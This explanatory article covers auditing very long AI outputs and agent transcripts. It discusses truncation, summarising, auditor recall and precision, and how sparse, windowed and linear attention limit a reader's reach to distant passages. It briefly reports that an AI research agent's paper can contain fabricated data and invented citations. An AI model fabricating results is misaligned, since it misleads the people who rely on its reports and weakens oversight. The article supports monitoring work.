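# Reading long AI outputs in full for oversight and auditing

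## What reading a long AI output involves

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from the text before it. People use these models to write research reports, stories and software. They also run them as agents, which work towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and receiving the results. Someone then has to check the output. A publisher may want to know whether a report contradicts itself, and a safety evaluator may want to know whether an agent touched files that its instructions prohibited. Models now produce far more text than people can read, so other language models do much of the checking. Here, "the writer" means the model that produced the text, and "the reader" means the model or tool that checks it.

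### How long the outputs are

Developers measure length in tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A token can be a single character or a whole word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives an average of about four characters per token for Gemini models, and 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens. At that rate, a million tokens is roughly 700,000 words, more than *War and Peace*.

A single AI answer can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, at least in principle. *From coding to cyber defence* (Kumari, 2026) gives the output limit of Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one million tokens, up from 64,000, compared with 300,000 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 128,000 for OpenAI's models. These limits also cover the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which leaves less room for the answer itself. Coding is one use for long outputs. Eastern Eye's *Google is giving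 its newest AI model a million-token memory* relays Google's account of a job in which Argon replaced 32,000 lines of a video decoder with a version in another programming language.

Agents produce the longest texts. The full record of an agent's run is its transcript, which *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines, under the name "trajectory", as every message in order:

$$\tau = C_1 \oplus \bigoplus_{k=1}^{K} \left(G_k \oplus R_k\right)$$

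Here C₁ is the opening instructions, G is what the model wrote at step k, and R is what the environment sent back, such as the contents of a file or the output of a program. The small ⊕ joins two texts end to end, and the large one does the same for all K steps in order. An auditor needs the R terms as much as the G terms, because checking an agent's claim that its tests passed requires the test output.

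In *Interlock* (2026), 32,370 agent runs averaged about 84,000 tokens, and one in twenty exceeded 171,500. The 1,170 research-agent transcripts in *IdeaTrail* (2026) are longer, with 98.5% exceeding 64,000 tokens and the longest reaching 255,865. Companies that monitor coding agents often encounter transcripts of more than 500,000 tokens, and in *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analyse a single AI research run of almost 13 million. They point out that an agent's final paper can look good even when it contains fabricated data and invented citations, so someone who reads only the paper can miss these problems.

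### What it costs a model to take in a text

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens that it accepts in one call. The answer usually has to fit in the window too. Gemini 4 Argon has 1,048,576 tokens for input, reasoning and answer together, according to Google, and NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* describes the same arrangement in a model from November 2026. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may take 922,000. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists one million. Subquadratic, a small company, claims a much larger window of four million tokens for its own model in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026).

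A model can already produce an output that a comparable model can barely fit in its input, or can't fit at all. An output of one million tokens exceeds GPT-6 Astra's input limit. It would fit in Argon's window, leaving 48,576 tokens for the auditor's instructions, the reasoning and the verdict. These comparisons are rough because companies split text into tokens differently. The 13-million-token run fits in none of these windows.

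Inside the window, attention is the mechanism by which one part of a text affects how the model processes another. If page 300 of a report contradicts page 10, attention is how information from page 10 gets to page 300. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of the earlier ones, and where the match is good it draws more heavily on the corresponding value. Nawrot, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Sparse Frontier*, give the standard formula, which for token i in a running text is

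$$A_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} V_j$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each query and key. Dividing by the square root of d keeps the scores in a moderate range. Softmax turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output O is the weighted average of the values. The sum stops at i because a language model uses only the current token and those before it. Each of a model's many layers runs many copies of this calculation, called heads, in parallel.

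The work comes in two phases that use computing resources quite differently. In prefill, the model processes the entire input before it writes anything. Each token attends to itself and every token before it, which makes n(n+1)/2 pairs for a text of n tokens. A text of 800,000 tokens has about 3.2 × 10¹¹ pairs for each attention head, roughly 10,000 times as many as a text of 8,000 tokens, though it is only 100 times as long. A model with 64 layers of 64 heads would repeat the calculation 4,096 times, for a total of some 1.3 × 10¹⁵ pairs for the longer text. The rest of the model's work grows only in proportion to length, as Nawrot and colleagues note, so attention takes a modest share of the computation for a short letter and most of it for a long transcript.

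The model then decodes, writing its verdict token by token. Each new token attends to the 800,000 before it, so a verdict of 1,000 tokens adds about 8 × 10⁸ pairs per head, 1/400 as many as prefill. The bottleneck in decoding is memory. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of all earlier tokens, the model stores them in a KV cache, which grows with every token, and the hardware must reload it at each step. If a model stores 250 kilobytes per token across all its layers, the cache for 800,000 tokens takes up 200 gigabytes, and writing the 1,000-token verdict means moving about 200 terabytes.

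The prices customers pay reflect little of this curve. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for requests above 272,000 tokens, so reading 800,000 tokens costs $16, excluding output. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced a flat rate of $5 per million for Opus 4.6 at any length, which makes the same reading $4. Either amount is small for one important transcript, but the total is large if a company pays it for every transcript its agents produce in a day.

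### How text gets left out

When a text is too long or too expensive to read in full, the usual solution is to truncate it, or leave part of it out. The crudest way is to cut off the end. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) keeps only the first K tokens of each transcript when preparing training data. That may be reasonable for training, but an auditor who did it would not learn how the run ended.

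A subtler kind of truncation removes the middle. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, describes long search conversations in which the model receives only the standing instructions, the first user message and the most recent messages, up to a limit of 100 messages and 100,000 tokens. The full trace can grow to 512,000 tokens, and by the end of a run that long, the model's input contains no more than a fifth of it.

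When the writer's context is truncated, it can contradict something from much earlier in the run because that passage is no longer in its context. This gives the auditor a reason to want the full trace, since a reader working under the same limit would miss the contradiction too. The definition of a trajectory given above applies only to set-ups in which the context keeps growing and nothing drops out. Some logs keep only recent records and drop everything earlier, including the original instructions. A reader of such a log may see an agent delete a folder and have no way to know that the user had forbidden it.

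Tool results are also often truncated. If a program prints 5,000 lines and the logging software keeps only the first 50, an error message on line 3,000 is lost. Extracting only the readable messages can also remove whole fields. The *IdeaTrail* transcripts contain 92.19 million tokens of message text but 135.98 million as complete records. Some of the difference is formatting and repeated tool definitions, so less is lost than the totals suggest, but a reader given only the message text still has an incomplete record.

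The last technique is summarising, which agent developers often call compaction. In the coding runs of *K2-Horizon*, each task in a chain starts in a fresh session with a condensed handoff from the previous one. A good summary keeps the gist, but an auditor may also need a detail that a later passage contradicts, and whoever writes the summary must decide what matters before anyone knows which detail that will be.

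Truncation can also happen without notice. Simons (2026), in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, reports complaints that Google's Gemini chat app lost track of conversations well short of the million tokens Google advertises for its paid plans. The evidence is weak because it comes from a couple of users, and because a dropped passage looks much the same from the outside as one the model had but failed to use. That ambiguity is a practical problem for anyone who relies on such a tool to read a document in full.

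### Four things a reader may have to find

The harm from truncation depends on what the reader is looking for. Suppose an AI system writes a report on the safety of twelve road bridges, with an introduction and one chapter per bridge, and the report has four faults.

Chapter 3 describes a crack 4 mm wide as "within the 3 mm limit". A reader can catch this error from that sentence alone.

In a long report, the introduction may state that every load test used a 30-tonne truck, while chapter 11 mentions in passing that the truck weighed 20 tonnes. Neither sentence looks wrong on its own. To notice the conflict, the reader must remember the first sentence, or have made a note of it, when they reach the second. The number of places where such a distant inconsistency could occur grows quickly with the length of the text, since 1,000 factual claims form 499,500 pairs.

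The report's introduction lists twelve bridges, but there is no chapter on bridge 7. This omission doesn't make any sentence in the report wrong, so no single passage reveals it. To detect it, the reader needs to know what the report should cover, for which the introduction's list is enough, and needs to have read everything else before concluding that the chapter is missing.

The fourth fault is that all eight measurements close to the line between pass and fail were rounded towards a pass. Each rounding is defensible on its own, but if either direction were equally likely, all eight would go towards a pass by chance in only one such report in 256.

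A reader given a random half of the text has an even chance of seeing the crack. Catching the error about the trucks requires both sentences, so the chance falls to about one in four. Truncation can hide the missing chapter and, worse, creates false faults, because every chapter cut from the text looks like one the writer forgot. It affects the rounding least, since a random sample of the borderline cases still leans one way, though less conclusively. A sample of only the opening chapters might mislead if the writer grew careless later.

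Nawrot and colleagues sort their test questions by dispersion (how hard the necessary information is to locate) and scope (how much of it there is), which roughly match the distinctions above. Asking for facts from particular chapters of a long story is low on both. Asking which item a character acquired just before another one is high in dispersion. Asking which chapters contain no purchase, or which ten words are the most frequent in a long list, is high in scope. The match is only rough because their questions specify what to look for, such as an item, a purchase or a word count, whereas nobody tells the auditor of the bridge report that the problem is the weight of a truck. Success on such questions is probably necessary for auditing, but it is hard to see how it could be sufficient.

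### Scoring a reader

Suppose a company has 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain one forbidden action each, and the reader flags 15 of those 20. The reader's recall, the share of real problems that it flags, is 75%. It also flags 49 of the 980 clean transcripts, for a false positive rate of 5%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 15 out of 64, or 23%, so a person following up the flags will find nothing wrong in about three cases out of four.

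Precision depends heavily on how common the problem is. If half of the transcripts in a test set were bad, the same reader's precision would be about 94%. If only 2 in 1,000 were bad, it would be about 3%, even though the reader's recall and false positive rate would be unchanged. A precision figure from a test set therefore means little without knowing what share of the cases were bad. Recall also has to be read alongside the false positive rate, since a reader that flags everything has perfect recall.

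Reading of long texts can also be measured by localisation, which is whether the reader identifies the passages at fault or only reports that a fault exists. A reader can flag a bad transcript because of something harmless on another page, and a yes-or-no score will count that as a success. Suppose the reader above points to the forbidden action itself in 9 of its 15 correct flags. The people reviewing its work then have the right place marked for 9 of the 20 real problems. For another 6, they have only a warning and a transcript of perhaps several hundred thousand tokens to search.

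## How windowed and sparse attention work

In full attention, the kind described so far, each token can draw on every earlier one. Sparse attention reduces computation by processing only some of these token pairs. The share it processes is the attention budget, so a model with a budget of 1/20 skips 95% of the pairs, a sparsity of 0.95. For an auditor, it matters which pairs a method skips and whether the model can go back to them later.

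Suppose the bridge report has 183 pages of about 700 tokens each, or roughly 128,000 tokens. It gives the load-test truck's weight as 30 tonnes on page 3 and 20 tonnes on page 180, about 124,000 tokens later. With full attention, each head compares "20 tonnes" directly with "30-tonne", but how much attention it then gives page 3 depends on its training. Over the whole report, each head compares about 8.2 billion pairs of tokens.

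Nawrot and colleagues classify sparse methods for already trained models by four design choices. The first is the unit that a method keeps or skips, such as single tokens, diagonals or square blocks. The second is whether it applies one fixed pattern to every text or estimates from each text which units are important. The third is whether it divides its budget evenly among the model's layers and heads or gives some of them more. The fourth is whether, while the model writes, it deletes the cache entries it skips or keeps them all.

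### Fixed patterns

The simplest pattern is a sliding window, in which each token attends only to the last w tokens, including itself. A text of n tokens then requires about n × w token pairs, so the computation grows in proportion to the text's length. With a window of 1,024 tokens, the bridge report requires about 131 million pairs per head, 1/63 of the number required by full attention. The KV cache for a layer with this window never needs more than 1,024 entries.

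A window of this size covers about a page and a half. On page 180, the layer can use text from no more than two pages back, so it can't directly connect the two truck weights. Stacked layers can carry information up to one window further per layer, but each step mixes it with everything else in the window.

Longformer, one of two designs from 2020 that added links beyond the window, lets a few chosen tokens, such as those of a question, attend to the whole text and lets the whole text attend to them. With g of these global tokens in a text of n tokens, this adds about 2 × n × g token pairs to compute. Information from page 3 can then reach page 180 in two steps. A global token attends to page 3 in one layer, and page 180 attends to that global token in the next. This route can carry only limited information, because the same few tokens also have to carry whatever matters from the rest of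 the report. It also requires global tokens to attend to text that comes after them. Tokens in today's language models attend only to earlier text, so a global token at the start of the report could not pick up anything from page 3.

BigBird kept the window and the global tokens and added random links. If each token had 200 random links among 126,000 candidates, the chance of a direct link from the "20" on page 180 to the "30" on page 3 would be about 1 in 630. Random links do more for indirect connections. Following 200 links from one token, and then 200 from each of those, reaches up to 40,000 tokens, so a third step connects nearly any pair, though each step adds another relay. *Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues, 2026) classes both designs as fixed patterns, and neither takes account of the text on pages 3 and 180.

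StreamingLLM, another older method, keeps the first few tokens of a text plus a sliding window and drops everything between them. It keeps the first tokens because softmax weights must add up to 1, so an attention head has to put weight somewhere even when nothing is relevant. Trained models tend to put it on the opening tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. Removing the sinks shifts that weight onto other tokens and spoils the output. In the bridge report, the first few tokens are part of the title, so keeping them doesn't preserve anything from page 3.

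Newer models can have the sink built in. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a learned score that counts only toward the total that softmax divides by. In the earlier softmax example, a sink score of 4 would lower the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, so a head that has found nothing relevant can add very little to the output.

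Tri-shape, a variant of StreamingLLM, gives the last tokens of the input full attention. This helps if the auditor's instructions come after the report, because the instruction tokens can then attend to both page 3 and page 180. The model has to compare the two pages while processing the instructions, since it processed page 180 without access to page 3. An instruction that mentions load tests has a fair chance of matching both passages. If the instruction is general, such as "find any contradictions", the truck weights may match it no better than thousands of other details do.

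### Patterns chosen by content

Some methods inspect the text before choosing pairs and need no retraining. Attention can be pictured as a square table with a row for each query and a column for each key. Vertical-Slash, a 2024 method used in the Qwen 2.5-1M models, keeps some whole columns and some diagonals of this table. Keeping a column lets all later tokens draw on one earlier token. Keeping a diagonal lets each token draw on the token a fixed distance before it, such as 500 places back.

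Vertical-Slash chooses columns and diagonals that score well for a small group of queries at the end of the input, on the assumption that the same ones matter throughout. With 1,000 columns and 1,000 diagonals, each token attends to at most 2,000 others, which comes to about 1/32 of all the pairs in the bridge report.

When the model processes page 180, it can therefore use "30-tonne" only if that column is among the 1,000. The last queries usually belong to the auditor's instructions, so the choice of columns depends on what the auditor asked, much as with Tri-shape. A diagonal could also connect the two passages, but only if it happened to be at the right distance.

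Block-Sparse divides the table into tiles, for example of 64 by 64 tokens. It averages the queries and keys within each block of text, scores the averages against each other and computes attention only in the best tiles. The bridge report has 2,000 blocks, so the method must score about 2 million pairs of blocks. Unlike a column, a tile can be specific to page 180, so the block with "20 tonnes" gets its own selection of earlier blocks. However, Kubicek and colleagues note that a summary of consecutive keys can hide a single relevant one. For example, "30-tonne truck" may take up five of the 64 tokens averaged in its block, and the other 59 may be about traffic management.

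Selecting individual tokens separately for each query would be better, but Nawrot and colleagues describe two problems with doing this in prefill. Calculating exact scores for every query would take about as much computation as the attention it is supposed to save. Scattered tokens are also slow to fetch, because fast attention software works on blocks. They found no training-free method that overcame both problems, so users have to choose between fine units shared by all queries and coarse units chosen for each group of queries.

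The budget can also adapt to the text. FlexPrefill and several related methods set a threshold, such as 95% of the attention weight, and each head keeps as many units as it takes to reach that threshold. A head with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 would keep all three tokens at 95% but drop the last at 90%. Heads whose attention is spread out therefore get a larger share of the computation. PyramidKV instead gives early layers a larger budget, because attention there tends to be more spread out. Both rules make sense on average, but a threshold removes the smallest weights first, and a distant contradiction may account for only a percent or two of a head's weight.

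### Deleting cache entries or keeping them

The KV cache for the bridge report takes up 32 gigabytes at the 250 kilobytes per token assumed earlier, and the hardware reloads it for every token of the verdict. SnapKV and Quest both reduce this memory traffic, but they treat the unused entries differently.

SnapKV scores the cached tokens with the last queries of the input, keeps the highest-scoring ones and deletes the rest. With a budget of 1/20, it cuts a 32-gigabyte cache to 1.6 gigabytes, so there is less to store and less to load. Quest keeps all 32 gigabytes, so it saves time but not memory. It groups the entries into blocks of consecutive tokens and stores a small summary of the keys in each block. As the model writes each token, Quest ranks the blocks against the current query and loads only the highest-ranked ones. With the same budget, it also loads about 1.6 gigabytes per step,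 but it can choose different blocks each time.

Suppose the verdict begins by discussing a crack on page 40 and turns to the load tests only at its 600th token. Quest can rank the block containing "30-tonne" low for the first 599 tokens and still load it for the 600th. SnapKV selects entries only once, at the start, and if it drops the "30-tonne" entry then, the system can't restore it from the remaining entries. It would have to process the report again from the first page to page 3, but the shortened cache contains no indication that this is necessary.

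H2O, an earlier deletion method, chooses which tokens to keep by how much attention each has received so far. This works poorly for finding inconsistencies between distant passages. If the truck's weight appears on page 3 and isn't mentioned again until page 180, it will have received little attention by then and may already have been deleted.

SnapKV and Quest act only after the model has read the text. If the model used full attention for prefill, it could attend to page 3 while processing page 180, and the mismatch may have left a trace in page 180's keys and values. The model might then report that the truck weight on page 180 conflicts with something earlier, but fail to quote page 3 because SnapKV has deleted that page's keys and values. This would count as a detection in a yes-or-no score and as a failure of localisation.

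### Selection that the model learns

Since 2025, developers have increasingly trained the selection along with the model. DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention does this from the start of training. It compresses each block of tokens into a learned summary and lets the query attend to the summaries. It then reuses those attention scores to decide which blocks to read in detail (Fu, Wang and Li, 2026, *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention*). A sliding window covers recent text. At page 180, the model can still use a summary of page 3, and it can read an exact figure from that page if the figure's block is selected. A similar design, Mixture of Block Attention, uses the plain average of a block's keys as its summary.

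DeepSeek later moved from blocks to single tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which adds a small scoring component, the indexer, to each attention layer. For the current token t, the indexer gives every earlier token s a score:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s\right)$$

H is the number of heads in the indexer, q and k are its own short queries and keys, and w is each head's weight, which depends on the current token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If two heads have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and their matches with "30-tonne" are 3 and −2, the score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8.

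The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. This is 1.6% of a 128,000-token input, or about three pages, and the tokens can come from anywhere in the report. The share of token pairs used over the whole report is higher, at about 3%, because tokens near the beginning have fewer predecessors, so 2,048 is a larger fraction of them.

The indexer itself scores all 8.2 billion pairs, so the total computation still grows with the square of the length. It saves computation on each score by using few heads and low-precision numbers.

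DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate full attention, in a warm-up on 2.1 billion tokens with the rest of the model frozen. For each layer, DeepSeek added up the attention of all heads, rescaled the sums to total 1, and trained the indexer to reproduce the resulting distribution. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, so that the model could adapt to reading only 2,048 tokens at a time.

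This target allows a rough estimate of whether the indexer would select the truck weights. Fewer than 2,048 tokens can each hold more than 1/2,048 of the total attention, so an indexer that matched the target perfectly would select every token above that share. In a layer with 128 heads, "30-tonne" would exceed it if a single head gave the token more than a sixteenth of its attention, so the token could be selected even if only one head specialised in matching figures.

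A real indexer only approximates the target, and it may be least accurate on rare kinds of link. After the warm-up, DeepSeek compared the indexer's scores with the main attention only on the tokens already selected, so training did not directly correct the indexer for wrongly leaving a token out. However, DSA keeps the whole cache, so a figure missed at one token or in one layer can still be picked up at the next.

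DeepSeek-V4 also compresses the cache before selecting from it. Its layers alternate between two designs. In compressed sparse attention, the model merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, with some overlap between neighbours, and an indexer picks the best 512 entries in V4-Flash, the smaller model, or the best 1,024 in V4-Pro. In heavily compressed attention, each entry stands for 128 tokens and the model attends to all the entries. Both designs add an uncompressed window of the last 128 tokens.

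For the bridge report, this produces 32,000 lightly compressed entries and 1,000 heavily compressed ones. In the lightly compressed layers, "30-tonne" shares an entry with only a few neighbouring words and probably stays fairly distinct, but the model can use that entry at page 180 only if the indexer picks it. In the heavily compressed layers, the model can always use the relevant entry at page 180, but that entry is a weighted average of nearly a fifth of a page. The weights are learned, so a number may count for more than the filler around it, but one entry can't preserve all 128 tokens exactly. The model doesn't keep the originals once they have left the window, so the compression can't be reversed, though it loses less information than deletion would.

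*DeepSeek-V4* reports that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs. V4-Pro's cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common full-attention configuration.

At greater lengths, selecting the right tokens takes longer than reading them. Kubicek and colleagues timed a sparse layer of GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on 10 million tokens of context. The indexer, which selects the tokens, took 98% of the prefill time. If it had taken no time, the layer would have been 58 times faster. In something like the 13-million-token research run described earlier, even this lightweight part of sparse attention becomes the bottleneck.

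Some models reduce computation by letting several layers share one selection of tokens. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) documents this in GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and LongCat-2.0, among others. The drawback for auditing is that if the layer making the selection leaves out a page, the layers that reuse the selection leave it out too.

Kubicek and colleagues propose grouping keys by similarity of content and having each query score the centres of the groups. The groups are arranged as a tree, so a query can discard most of the text after a few comparisons, and the work per query grows with the logarithm of the text's length. On GLM-5.3-Flash with 10 million tokens, their method made prefill in one attention layer 22.7 times faster than the model's own sparse attention. Grouping by content seems well suited to finding distant inconsistencies,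 because statements about the same truck may have similar keys wherever they appear. However, they tested the method on finding and connecting facts, including facts from different scientific papers, and that task is easier than finding contradictions that nobody has pointed to.

### Mixing layers, and linear attention

A model can use different kinds of attention in different layers. In Google's Gemma 3, five out of six layers have a sliding window of 1,024 tokens and the sixth has full attention. For the bridge report, a group of six such layers computes about 18% of the pairs that six full layers would, and stores about 17% of the cache. The full layer accounts for nearly all of both figures. It can still link page 3 directly to page 180, but only one layer in six can do this.

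Developers can also make the same division among the heads of a single layer. Tan and colleagues describe DuoAttention, which measures how much a model's output changes when each head can attend only to the sinks and the recent tokens. Heads whose restriction changes the output significantly keep full attention and a full cache. The others keep the restriction, which saves compute and memory. The result depends on the texts that developers use for the measurement. A head that is useful mainly for detecting contradictions would look unimportant if those texts contained none.

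Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a table of fixed size, called the state. In its basic form, the model adds each new key and value to the state S and uses the current query to read from it:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

With keys and values of 128 numbers each, the state has 16,384 numbers per head, regardless of the report's length. An ordinary cache for the bridge report would hold 2,000 times as many. The computation per token is constant, but tokens no longer have their own entries, so the truck weight from page 3 is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has read. Fu and colleagues point out that such a state can lose information needed for precise recall.

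Many current models use versions of the delta rule, which revises the state instead of only adding to it:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The term S_{t−1}k_t is the value the state already returns for the new key. The rule subtracts it and writes the new value in its place, with β controlling how completely. This keeps the state up to date, which is useful for most purposes but not for finding contradictions. If "30-tonne truck" and "20-tonne truck" have similar keys, storing the second weight partly erases the first. The state still holds the old weight just before the new one is stored, so a trained model could register the mismatch then, but the evidence is weaker afterwards. This is presumably one reason developers combine linear layers with layers that can look up individual tokens.

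### What current models use

Tan and colleagues compiled 59 records of model releases since 2022 and could classify 58 of them by attention design. None of the six from 2022 and 2023 combined different kinds of attention, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026. They also compared eleven leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, as of September 2026. The table below lists these models and adds Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November, and what each design implies for the bridge report.

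| Model | Attention layers | Access from page 180 to the exact figure on page 3 |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | Full attention throughout | In every layer |
| Kimi K3 | 69 linear, 24 full | In 24 of 93 layers |
| Qwen3.8 (27B and 2.4T) | Three linear for each full layer | In a quarter of the layers |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 60 windowed, 10 full | In 10 of 70 layers |
| MiniMax-M3 | 57 sparse, 3 full | In 3 of 60 layers, and elsewhere if selected |
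| GLM-5.3 | DSA throughout | Only if selected |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 linear, 24 DSA | Only if selected, in 24 of 93 layers |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 linear, 11 DSA | Only if selected, in 11 of 45 layers |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Three linear for each sparse layer | Only if selected, in a quarter of the layers |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | Lightly compressed with selection, and heavily compressed | Never uncompressed; four-token entries if selected |
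| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Compressed with selection, plus a window | Never uncompressed; some layers reuse a selection |

The table shows what each model can access, not how well it reads. A model can have access to page 3 in every layer and still miss the conflict, and Tan and colleagues caution that a model's quality also depends on its size and training. They note that all eleven models keep some way of looking up earlier text entry by entry, so linear attention has not replaced this ability in any of them.

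Other descriptions of these models agree with the table. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports 21 layers with selection and 20 heavily compressed layers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller sibling of V4 Pro. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* gives the same 34 and 11 layers for GLM-5.3-Flash as the table does. Z.ai's documentation page *GLM-5.3-Flash* describes the model as the first leading open-source model to combine sparse and linear attention. Kimi (2026) describes Kimi Delta Attention, its form of linear attention, as one of the two foundations of K3.

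A model's access to earlier text can change from one version to the next. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, explains that K3's 24 full-attention layers drew on all the preceding text. In K3.1 Pro, an indexer selects up to 2,048 positions for each query in those layers, though the rest remain available for later selections. If a company moved its auditing from K3 to K3.1 Pro, its auditing model would therefore access page 3 of a document differently, even with the same instructions and documents.

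Much less is public about closed models. Tan and colleagues worked mainly from papers, technical reports, model cards and released configurations, and their comparison of leading models includes only open-weight ones. Google and OpenAI have published the designs of some open models, and Nawrot and colleagues note that both Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss use sliding windows, but that doesn't establish which kind of attention Gemini 4 Argon or GPT-6 Astra uses. A closed model's advertised context window shows an auditor how much text the model accepts, but not how many of the token pairs it computes. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, for example, accepts a million tokens, but at the end of an input that long, each selecting layer reads only 1,024 of about 250,000 compressed entries, or 0.4%.

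## What proofs say about distant contradictions

Some limits on a reader come from its design, regardless of how it was trained. Mathematicians have proved several that are relevant to finding contradictions between distant passages. Most of these proofs concern simple artificial tasks, so applying them to a real report takes some care.

### How far information travels through stacked windows

In a model whose layers all use sliding windows of w tokens, each layer can carry information forward by at most w − 1 tokens, so L layers can carry it at most L × (w − 1) tokens. Mistral 7B, an older open model that ZeroEntropy's *Sliding-Window Attention* uses as an example, has 32 layers and a window of 4,096, which gives a limit of 131,040 tokens. The two truck weights in the bridge report are about 124,000 tokens apart. Information about "30-tonne" can therefore reach page 180, but only if at least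 31 of the 32 layers carry it forward, by almost the maximum distance on average.

With a window of 1,024 tokens, the same 32 layers reach only 32,736 tokens, or about 47 pages, so nothing on page 3 can affect how the model processes page 180. Training can't change this, and neither can reasoning written after the last page, because page 3 is out of reach from there too. The model would have to write notes while page 3 was still within reach.

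These limits describe how far information could travel. *Stacking SWA Notes* distinguishes this reach from influence, or how much a distant token actually affects the output. In a 2025 MIT HAN Lab essay, *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, Guangxuan Xiao argues that the usable reach is only a small multiple of w, however many layers the model has.

The blog post *what i've been reading* (2025) goes through the derivation. In the simplest version, every token spreads its attention evenly over its window, so each layer draws on text a random distance back, between 0 and w − 1 tokens. Over many layers, these distances add up to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.29w√L. The post takes twice that as the effective range, which gives about 13,400 tokens for 32 layers and a window of 4,096. However, this figure measures the curve's width, and its centre is about 65,000 tokens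 back, because an average hop covers half a window. Page 3 still has almost no effect on page 180, because under these assumptions text 124,000 or more tokens back supplies roughly 10⁻²⁸ of the total influence.

A more realistic version includes residual connections, which pass each token's own representation on to the next layer:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = \alpha\, h_t^{(\ell-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{SWA}\!\left(h^{(\ell-1)}\right)_t$$

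Here h is the token's representation, SWA is the output of sliding-window attention, and α is the share that the token keeps from itself, which the post puts at 0.9 to 0.99. Every hop multiplies the signal by 1 − α, and crossing d tokens takes at least d/w hops. The signal therefore falls to 1% at a distance of

$$d_{1\%} = w\,\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

This is 2w if α is 0.9 and about 1.5w if α is 0.95. With a 4,096-token window, 2w is 8,192 tokens, or 12 pages of the bridge report.

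This formula leaves out the number of layers because it follows a single route. A signal can make its hops in any of the layers, and 32 layers offer 4,960 ways to place three hops, so under the same assumptions a deeper model has a somewhat longer range. The correction is still too small for a signal from page 3, which needs a hop in at least 31 of the 32 layers. The assumption of even attention matters more, because a trained head can put nearly all its weight on one token, and a hop through such a head loses much less of the signal. So L × w is a strict limit, while 2w is an estimate from a simplified model.

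Full attention avoids the hops but has its own form of dilution, because softmax gives every token some weight and each added token takes a little from the others. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, the weights approach an even spread as the text grows. For example, a token that scores 10 points above all the others gets 73% of the weight in a text of 8,000 tokens, 15% in one of 128,000 and 2% in one of a million. As a remedy, the paper replaces softmax with a function that gives weak matches a weight of exactly zero.

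### Contradictions as a search over pairs

An auditor usually doesn't know which two passages to compare, and a report with 2,000 claims contains 1,999,000 pairs of claims. Computer scientists have studied whether a program can find a pair with a particular property with much less work than checking nearly all of them.

Their standard example, the orthogonal vectors problem, translates easily into contradictions. Suppose exactly one of the twelve bridges has a corroded bearing, and many statements in the report narrow down which one. One statement puts it on bridge 1, 4 or 9, and another on bridge 2 or 7. Each statement can be written as a list of twelve digits, with a 1 for every bridge it allows and a 0 for the rest. Two statements contradict each other exactly when no position has a 1 in both lists. Such lists are called orthogonal, and the problem is to decide whether a collection contains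 an orthogonal pair.

Comparing every pair among n lists takes about n² steps. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is that no method does substantially better on all inputs. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no method solves every case with n lists of length c log n in O(n^{2−ε}) steps. A method that took n^{1.99} steps at every such length would refute the conjecture, but one that was 20 times faster than checking all pairs would not.

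Nobody has proved the conjecture. It follows from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which roughly holds that testing whether a logical formula can be true sometimes takes nearly as long as trying every combination of values. A proof of that hypothesis would settle the P versus NP question, so one is unlikely soon. Many researchers believe both conjectures, but the results that depend on them would lose their support if they are false.

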